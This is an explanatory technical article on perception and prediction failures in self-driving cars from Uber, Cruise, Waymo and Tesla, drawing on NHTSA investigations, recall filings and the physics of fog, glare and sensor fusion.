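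The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's system recognised the emergency. The braking prevented the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of its path, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so real results would probably have been somewhat worse.

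### Causes and changes at Uber

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, though it does not assign legal fault or divide blame into percentages. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

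The NTSB listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

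The unstable labels probably came from a learned classifier. Some instability is to be expected, because a distant person returns few lidar points and a person with a bicycle has an unusual outline. The NTSB attributes the other failures to the system's design. The system deleted an object's history when its label changed, did not account for people crossing between crosswalks, and withheld hard braking. Under these rules, uncertainty about how to classify Herzberg kept the system from responding to her.

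Uber changed all of them. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point along the road. It no longer delayed braking, and it braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the speed at impact to about 35 km/h.

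The company also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put two people in each car again. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some changes before the crash. When Uber ran a September 2018 version of its software on the crash data, the system labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers already knew. Road testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), where driving is much easier.

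### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian, Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines details from both reports into a single timeline.

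The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal. The robotaxi had already been tracking her for about 30 seconds. Its learned model predicted that she would leave its lane before it arrived, and the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph (9 to 22 km/h) while she crossed that lane. The prediction was right, but Koopman argues that speeding up toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk was inconsistent with California's traffic rules.

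Oncoming traffic then forced the woman to stop in front of the Nissan. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi itself hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) about two seconds after those predictions. Within another second, the robotaxi stopped tracking her and then detected her only intermittently.

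She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 m in front of the car. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car sent its braking command about half a second later, the same reaction time that Schoettle assumed for a machine. By then it had no stable track of a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead and treated it as a possible person. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its left front wheel ran over her.

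### Why the robotaxi pulled over

The software's next action depended on where it located the impact, which it inferred from the object's tracked position just before contact. The car's body hid much of the woman from the lidar. According to a passage of Exponent's report quoted by The Autopian, the system placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, and so recorded a side impact.

The robotaxi responded by trying to pull over out of traffic and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a further crash. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but according to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that an error about the car's own location was also one reason it kept driving.

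The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her body resisted the motion and made a wheel slip. The software registered this as a fault in the car's movement, and the car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that fault, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 m). A side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the system detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

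Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over. They had a video that showed the woman on the hood, but the car did not need their approval to move. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking, though the human driver of the Nissan fled the scene.

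The division between learned components and rules is less clear here than in Tempe. Koopman identifies the path prediction as learned, and the loss of the woman's track was a perception failure. Pulling over after a side impact, without waiting for a human to check, looks like a rule that engineers had set. That rule required an accurate position for the woman when the system's track of her was least reliable.

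### Disclosure and changes at Cruise

Quinn Emanuel stressed that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Exponent found no hardware or software faults, but it said the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that she might re-enter its lane contributed to the crash. Koopman accepts that the Nissan hit her first but puts more weight on the robotaxi's design, because a driverless car has to cope with other people's crashes. Cruise employees had called it "unrealistic" to expect the system to track a pedestrian through such an event. Exponent thought at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

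Most of the consequences for the company followed from how it handled disclosure. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out that it had then dragged her. Cruise's own account acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. According to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024), Quinn Emanuel's review found no intentional deception. The review did blame poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

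Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, and filed a recall of 950 vehicles on 7 November. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was, for instance if a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Cruise updated its collision-detection software and created the post of chief safety officer. Changing how the car responds after a crash would not by itself stop the tracker from losing a person whom another car has just hit.

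### Remembering people who are out of sight

In San Francisco, detections of the person became intermittent, so Uber's remedy of keeping an object's old positions when its label changes would not have been enough. People handle such gaps through object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. A driver who sees someone fall in front of the car and disappear below the hood knows roughly where that person must be.

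A tracker can do something similar by "coasting", which means continuing a track without new detections. It assumes the object keeps moving at its last known speed and widens the area where the object might be. An error of 0.5 m/s in the estimated speed can add a metre of error to the position after two seconds, and more if the object turns or speeds up. Most trackers delete a track after a set number of missed detections, because tracks that began with a false detection would otherwise remain as phantom obstacles. Investigations of software from 2018 and 2023 don't establish how long current robotaxis keep track of a hidden pedestrian.

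Simple coasting would have failed in San Francisco too. The woman was moving at 2.6 mph (1.2 m/s) when the Nissan hit her, and camera images showed her separating from it about 1.7 seconds later. In that time she would have moved 2 m at her earlier speed, but could have travelled up to 17 m at the Nissan's impact speed. To follow her, the tracker would have had to recognise the collision and link her motion to the car's.

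However, the system could have responded safely without knowing exactly where she was. It had recently tracked a pedestrian near the car, had then registered an impact, and could no longer locate her. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from its remote assistants before moving again. Such a rule would leave more robotaxis stopped in the road after minor collisions, and Cruise was already in conflict with the city because its cars had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews.

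## Objects whose shape or motion the system misjudged

A driving system can track an object continuously and still misjudge where it will go or whether it needs to be avoided. Between 2022 and 2025, robotaxis run by Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo hit a bus, a towed pickup truck, a utility pole and several chains and gates. The collisions were minor, but the companies' recall filings explain some of them in unusual detail.

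### From an object to a box

An object detector reduces the sensor data about an object to a class and a box. Seven numbers usually define a three-dimensional box: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading, the direction it points. The system then often predicts the object's motion from its box, class and track, without using the original points or pixels.

A box suits most cars, which are rigid and roughly rectangular and travel in the direction they point. The heading is useful because wheels roll forward and barely slide sideways. When a car starts to turn, its heading changes before it has moved far to the side, so the heading shows the turn earlier than the position does.

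Other vehicles do not fit well in a single box. An articulated bus might have two sections, each 9 m long and 2.5 m wide. If it bent 40 degrees at the joint, a single box around it would measure about 17.8 by 5.4 m, and more than half of that area would be empty road. Engineers can give each section its own box, but the software then needs a rule for how the two boxes move together.

### The articulated bus

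On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) shows that the car had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop ahead. The rear section then hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus slowed, the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, although the rear was in plain view and slowing. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*.

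This kind of error grows quickly. If the bus was travelling at 8 m/s and braked at 2 m/s², a constant-speed prediction would have put the rear of the bus 1 m too far ahead after one second, 4 m after two and 9 m after three.

Cruise's software was doing something close to coasting, which did harm here because the software gave more weight to the remembered front of the bus than to its visible rear. Since the two sections are joined, the software could instead have inferred from the slowing rear that the front was slowing too. Human drivers following a bus usually can't see its front, so they watch the back.

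In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, gives a different explanation. She writes that Cruise blamed a model that guessed the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that this model rejected correct lidar data. Neither claim appears in Cruise's filing, which says the software represented the bus as two sections, not one rigid body. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, gave the same account in a blog post quoted by Government Technology. The filing is probably more reliable on the mechanism, but Cummings is right that the software relied on a prediction instead of good measurements.

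Cruise had introduced the faulty part of the software on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash. It updated all its cars two days after the crash and then filed a recall covering 300 systems. It said the same scenario would not recur but did not explain how the new release handled hidden sections.

### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, several minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane. The pickup was facing backwards and at an angle behind it, so part of the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to the right. Each Waymo approached from behind and hit the pickup at a low relative speed. The tow truck did not stop after the first collision.

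The pickup sat at an angle because of its front wheels, which were at the rear because it was facing backwards. Waymo reports that they were steered well to one side. Once a towed vehicle settles at a constant angle, every part of it moves in the same direction as the tow truck. Its trailing wheels must roll in that direction, so the body's angle to the road equals the steering angle. With the wheels turned by 20 degrees, a point 5 m along the pickup from the tow hitch would be 1.7 m to one side of the hitch.

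Suppose that the tow truck drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and that the prediction software expects the pickup to move along the line of its own body. If v is the speed and φ the angle between the body and the true direction of travel, the predicted position after t seconds is

forward: vt cos φ, sideways: vt sin φ.

The real pickup moves vt forward and not at all sideways.

| Seconds ahead | Real movement | Predicted, body at 10° | Predicted, body at 20° |
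|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m forward | 9.8 m forward, 1.7 m left | 9.4 m forward, 3.4 m left |
| 2 | 20 m forward | 19.7 m forward, 3.5 m left | 18.8 m forward, 6.8 m left |
| 3 | 30 m forward | 29.5 m forward, 5.2 m left | 28.2 m forward, 10.3 m left |

The predicted movement is to the left because the pickup's trailing end stuck out to the right, so the line of its body pointed back toward the turn lane. At 20 degrees, the pickup would seem about to leave the Waymo's lane within a second, but it stayed there. The angle never changed, so the prediction would have been wrong again in every cycle.

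This explanation is a reconstruction, not one Waymo has published. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which fits the example but doesn't specify which assumption failed. The software might instead have expected the pickup to drive the way its front pointed, but then it would have predicted a truck coming toward the Waymo, which should have made the car brake. As in Tempe, extending a straight line through the object's recent positions would have predicted its path nearly correctly.

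Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare. However, every car in its fleet ran similar software, so if one car misjudged a tow truck, the next car to meet that truck was likely to misjudge it too. Waymo updated all 444 affected systems between 20 December and 12 January but did not disclose what the update changed.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists another incident involving a towed object. In May 2024, a Waymo in Phoenix repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), the agency then asked how the system accounts for objects that are normally stationary but that it detects as moving. A tree on a trailer is a hard case for any software that uses an object's class to decide whether it can move.

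### The utility pole

Eight days after the incident with the towed tree, an empty Waymo in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. This time the object was stationary and the system had detected it, but the perception software had given the pole a low "damage score", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024).

Waymo has not published how the score works, but it presumably rates how much harm a collision with the object would do. Driving systems need some such measure. Popular Science's *Why are 'driverless' cars still hitting things?* points out that a car would not get far if it stopped or swerved for every small branch. But a wrong score can cancel out a correct detection. If a planner multiplied the probability of contact by a damage score, and that score was 1 for a car but mistakenly 0.01 for a pole, certain contact with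 the pole would count the same as a 1% chance of hitting a car. Better sensors would not help, because the system would already have detected the pole.

The crash required three conditions besides the low score. The pole had to stand in the car's intended path. It had to be within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge marked on the map between it and the driving surface. There also had to be no other object nearby that the car would avoid, so a parked car or a bin next to the pole might have prevented the crash. Most poles stand behind a kerb, and if the map marks the kerb, the car keeps away from them whatever their score. The Drive's *Waymo recalls robotaxis to give telephone poles a higher damage score* reports that the poles in this alley stood at street level inside yellow lines.

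Waymo had updated the software and the map on all 672 affected systems by 6 June. The software update corrected the low score, according to The Robot Report, and the new map added hard edges near poles. The map protects cars only from poles that Waymo has recorded, so the software change matters more for new poles and those Waymo missed.

### Chains and gates

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 systems and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had cited seven of the collisions, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. The filing attributes them to how the system detected the object or responded to the detection, so it is unclear whether the software missed thin barriers or detected them and treated them as passable.

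The lidar was probably not always the weak point. At the 0.1-degree resolution that Schoettle lists, rows of lidar points are 3.5 cm apart at 20 m, so the lidar can miss a 1 cm thick chain hanging between two rows. At 3 m the rows are about half a centimetre apart, and the same chain should return points along its whole visible length. A car travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h) can stop within 3 m on a dry road if it reacts within half a second. The system should therefore have had enough data to stop at that speed, unless the sensors had a blind spot close to the car.

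Many of these barriers hang across the entrances of car parks, where cars move slowly. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6838* (2023), one of the crash reports behind the agency's investigation, describes a Waymo hitting a hanging chain at 2 mph (3 km/h) in Tempe in November 2023. A person driving at that speed might also overlook a thin grey chain, but would have a reason to look for one at the entrance to a closed car park.

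Waymo had been working on the problem before NHTSA asked about it. The company released the final update on 7 November 2024, finished installing it on 26 December and decided on the recall the following May. It claims that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but not that it eliminated them. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10631* (2025) describes another Waymo hitting a chain in Tempe at 2 mph in April 2025, and NHTSA's *Report 30270-11805* (2025) describes one hitting a chain in Austin at 8 mph that September. The weakness therefore persisted in some form, but we can't tell from these cases whether the collision rate fell, especially since Waymo's fleet was growing.

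### NHTSA's investigation of Waymo

NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo on 13 May 2024 over 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, which it listed in *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024). Ten days later it had found nine more incidents. The agency was concerned that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

The agency closed the investigation on 25 July 2025 without further action, citing the pole recall, the chain-and-gate recall and its own analysis of the data (Shepardson, 2025, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*). By then the count had reached 367 incidents, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to press accounts (Asianet Newsable, 2025; *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

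The count grew partly because NHTSA had asked Waymo for every case it knew of since July 2021 in which a car hit a stationary object, responded wrongly to a traffic signal or sign, or probably broke a traffic law. The 367 incidents therefore cover more than misjudged objects, and the press figures do not separate out the crashes with chains, gates or poles from the total of 109.

### Marking filled space instead of naming objects

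An occupancy grid avoids some of the problems with boxes because it records only which cells are filled. A bent bus fills a bent row of cells, and the empty road beside it stays unmarked. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told Popular Science about a level 4 car that failed to recognise a trailer hitched behind a truck. A grid could still have marked the trailer as an obstacle.

Some grids also include an estimated velocity for each filled cell. With cells half a metre wide and ten lidar sweeps a second, the area filled by the towed pickup moves two cells straight ahead between sweeps. Software that extended this motion would predict that the pickup would stay partly in the Waymo's lane, without needing to know which way the pickup was pointing.

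Thin objects remain difficult to detect. At 10 m, about 29 rows of lidar pulses cross a cell half a metre high, and a chain 1 cm thick blocks at most one of them. If the software counts each pulse that passes through as evidence of free space, it will mark the cell as empty. Engineers can give one reflected pulse more weight than many that pass through, but the software may then also mistake raindrops and dust for obstacles.

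A grid also does not show what would happen if the car drove into a filled cell. Long grass, a plastic bag and a utility pole all fill space, so the planner still needs a class or a damage score to tell them apart, and that step failed in the Phoenix alley. The grid contains little information about what connects one filled area to another, so a car on a tow rope and the vehicle towing it may appear as two separate areas with a passable gap between them.

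When the rear of the San Francisco bus blocked the view of its front, a grid based only on current sensor data would have marked the cells ahead of the rear section as unknown. That would have been safer than assuming that the front was still moving, as long as the planner responded to the slowing rear. But a planner also has to predict what might emerge from hidden space, which requires some information about what the objects are and how they usually behave.

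## Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Fog can hide a stopped car as completely as a bus can, but fog has no outline for a detector to mark. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on cameras alone. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

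### What happens to the image

Fog droplets and dust grains scatter light. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, and stray light from the surroundings takes its place. The car's contrast, meaning the difference between its brightness and the background's as a share of the background's, falls exponentially with distance:

C = C₀e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air, d the distance and β a measure of how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which the contrast of a black object has fallen to 5%. For a visibility of 60 m, β is about 0.05 per metre. The table shows what remains of a black object seen against this fog, in an image with 256 brightness levels in which the fog is white.

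| Distance | Contrast | Difference in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22% | 57 |
| 60 m | 5% | 13 |
| 90 m | 1.1% | 3 |
| 114 m | 0.3% | Less than 1 |

Dust has a similar effect but is patchier, so a car can enter a thick plume with almost no warning.

Glare reduces contrast at every distance. When the sun shines into a camera, light scatters in the lens and the windscreen and spreads a bright veil over the image. Suppose the back of a car has a brightness of 500 units and the road behind it 1,000, a contrast of 50%. If the veil adds 9,000 units to both, they become 9,500 and 10,000, and the contrast falls to 5%. If the pixels can record no more than 8,000 units, both areas appear equally white, and no later processing can separate them. A shorter exposure avoids this but darkens the rest of the scene. A driver can lower the visor or move their head, but the camera is fixed.

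Fog and glare may also hide the dark edge where an obstacle meets the road. The 2019 networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested used this edge to detect obstacles. In the fog described above, even a black shadow 30 m away would be 78% as bright as the fog itself. Tesla's networks are newer and may depend less on this edge.

### Why a model can stay confident

A classifier usually computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1. With two answers whose scores are a and b, the confidence in the first is

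e^a/(e^a + e^b).

If a patch of fog scores 5 for "background" and 1 for "vehicle", the model is 98% confident that the patch is background. That percentage only compares the available answers with each other, and "too foggy to tell" is not normally one of them. A smooth grey patch may also resemble the open road and sky in the training images, so the model can be confidently wrong when fog hides a car.

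Even well-calibrated confidence scores reflect how often a model was right on data like its training data. They are unreliable on images unlike that data, called out-of-distribution images, and thick fog or a low sun may be rare in the training recordings. Object detectors also score only the objects they report, so a missed object has no score. If it was the only object ahead, the planner gets the same empty list as it would on a clear road.

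A car therefore needs a separate check on the quality of its images. Tesla introduced one when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. NHTSA calls this check a degradation detection system. It is meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver.

### What NHTSA found

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including one that killed a person and another that injured one. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

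NHTSA first described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026 it described the problem more narrowly, as a failure to detect that the system's view has degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each one, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, and it warned the driver too late, or not at all, that it might miss an obstacle.

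The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, almost seven months later, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them, though not necessarily prevented them, if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly.

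The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA is examining why Tesla submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Calculating a crash rate would also require data on how far people drove with FSD in poor visibility.

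### Two seconds to act

A car travelling at 29 m/s (104 km/h) covers 60 m in about 2.1 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is

29 × 1.5 + 29²/(2 × 6) ≈ 44 + 70 = 114 m.

With 60 m of visibility, a driver who reacts as soon as a stopped car becomes visible would still hit it at about 25 m/s (91 km/h). A driver who needs three seconds to react, perhaps because they have to look up first, would hit it before braking. A moving vehicle is much easier to avoid. If the car ahead is travelling at a steady 20 m/s, the driver needs only about 20 m of extra gap to match its speed.

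The car therefore has to warn the driver about degraded vision when the fog appears, well before any obstacle does, and it also has to slow down. With 60 m of visibility, this driver could stop in time from at most about 70 km/h. A machine that reacted in half a second could stop from about 86 km/h, but only if it detected the obstacle at the full 60 m.

NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. In 2025, the agency had already objected to a new function that recommended engaging FSD when the driver might not be able to supervise it continuously.

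### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), whose 24 requests cover much more than the nine crashes. The agency asked which conditions the system can't recognise, how long it takes to detect the others, and how far ahead it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data used to train and test two versions of the degradation detector.

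Several requests concern the alerts. In 2024, Tesla changed the color of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants to know why and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A high rate of false alarms could be one reason for the change. Suppose visibility is poor in one minute in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but raises an alarm in 1% of the clear ones. Drivers would then get about ten false alarms for each correct one. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would also miss more fog or detect it later.

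NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

The NHTSA request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had submitted the document earlier in the investigation, and the agency now wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show what the tests found or whether they apply to current software.

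Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the crash data and false braking. The investigation appears to have remained open in early December 2026, with no recall.

During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting", which would eliminate the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw readings, which preserve finer differences in brightness than a processed image does. That could help when stray light reduces contrast, but not when pixels are saturated or fog has scattered the light away before it reaches the camera. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the software or which cars had it.

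FSD version 15, which Tesla began releasing on 21 November 2026, is supposed to handle speed better in bad weather. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), it also monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving profiles. Better speed handling might reduce the risk in fog, but looser monitoring could make the driver a less reliable backup.

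### Emergency vehicles with flashing lights

The flashing lights that should make a parked police car or fire engine easier to notice could also interfere with a camera. At 30 frames a second, a light that flashes twice a second is on for seven or eight frames and then off for about as many. If the lit frames are overexposed and the unlit ones too dark, a detector may find the vehicle only intermittently. A tracker that deletes objects after a few missed detections could then keep losing it.

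The crash record is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Teslas using Autopilot after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones (Digital Trends, 2026). Those scenes also had stationary vehicles in or near the lane, which could have caused the crashes even if the lights had no effect. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare how the system responds to the same parked vehicle with its lights off, steady and flashing.

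Tesla's recall of 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023 did not address that question. It made Autopilot's alerts more prominent and let the car suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA questioned the remedy in April 2024, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

There is even less evidence about a more recent crash. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, the crash would raise questions about hazard detection and driver monitoring, but it would not show that the flashing lights caused the crash.

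### Braking for nothing

The opposite error, often called phantom braking, is a false detection that makes the car brake on an empty road. NHTSA opened an investigation into it on 16 February 2022, after 354 complaints about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). It closed the case on 29 June 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the decision on 2 July, the same day as the information request about poor visibility.

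By then, NHTSA and Tesla had reports on about 25,900 vehicles, or 3.7% of the 695,000 under investigation. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. The 2019 depth networks had learned to treat a dark edge on the road as the bottom of an obstacle, and a network that had learned the same thing might react this way, but NHTSA did not identify the cause.

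NHTSA found no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop. A driver following two seconds behind at 29 m/s (65 mph) has a gap of 58 m, which shrinks by about 9 m if the car ahead loses 20 mph over two seconds and the follower keeps a constant speed. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

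A car that stops completely in a motorway lane is far more dangerous than one that only slows down. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases in which Teslas stopped on freeways before other vehicles hit them. The reason the cars stopped is unknown, so false detections may not have been involved.

If the software requires more evidence before it brakes, phantom braking decreases, but the car is more likely to miss a faint shape in fog. Better perception can reduce both errors, whereas changing the threshold alone reduces one and increases the other. In its July request, NHTSA asked Tesla about every change since April 2023 intended to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had led to more missed detections.

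### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Musk defends using only cameras by pointing out that people drive with their eyes and brain. Roads are built for sight, and radar can't read a traffic light or find a painted lane line, so a car needs excellent vision whatever other sensors it has. Even with radar, it would have to slow down in thick fog because it could no longer see the lane.

His second argument is that radar made the system worse. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that vision became so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. This argument has a sound technical basis. Seen from a radar mounted half a metre above the road, a bridge 5 m high and 100 m away is only 2.6 degrees above the horizontal. A radar that resolves 5 degrees can't separate the bridge from a car stopped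 under it, and the radar approaches both at the same speed. If the software acts on such signals, the car brakes for bridges, and if it ignores them, radar doesn't help with a stopped car.

An extra sensor can make a position estimate worse if its readings are given too much weight. Suppose a camera estimates a car's sideways position with a typical error of 0.5 m, and a radar does so with an independent error of 2 m. The best weighted average of the two has an error of 0.49 m, hardly better than the camera alone. An equally weighted average has an error of 1.03 m, about twice the camera's.

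In fog, the same calculation gives radar most of the weight. If the camera's error grows to 10 m and the radar's stays at 2 m, the best weighted average has an error of 1.96 m. But the software must detect that the camera has become unreliable, or it will keep giving the camera too much weight.

The argument for using independent sensors is that they fail for different reasons. Fog reduces contrast in all eight cameras at once. It barely scatters automotive radar, whose waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet. Radar also measures closing speed directly, which would be valuable in crashes where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Jalopnik makes the same argument for lidar, but lidar uses light, so fog and snow degrade it too.

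A second kind of sensor can also reveal that the first has failed. If radar detects an object slowing down 50 m ahead and the cameras detect nothing, the disagreement suggests that the cameras may be impaired. The conflict between sensors that Tesla regarded as noise could therefore have helped its system detect when the cameras were degraded. A camera-only system has to judge the quality of its images mainly from the images themselves.

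The comparison with people also supports less than Musk claims, because it shows only that vision can be enough when there is something to see. In thick fog, people drive safely only if they notice how little they can see and slow down, and NHTSA is concerned that FSD fails to detect how little its cameras can see. Musk may not think radar is useless. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, reports that he privately acknowledged that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but thought no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

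Complaints about false braking began to rise in November 2021, a few months after Tesla started removing radar, and NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data matched the timing of that change. This counts against the idea that dropping radar solved the problem. But publicity about a recall and the investigation coincided with surges in complaints. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. If the updates caused the decline, Tesla reduced false braking without bringing radar back, although some owners may have stopped complaining.

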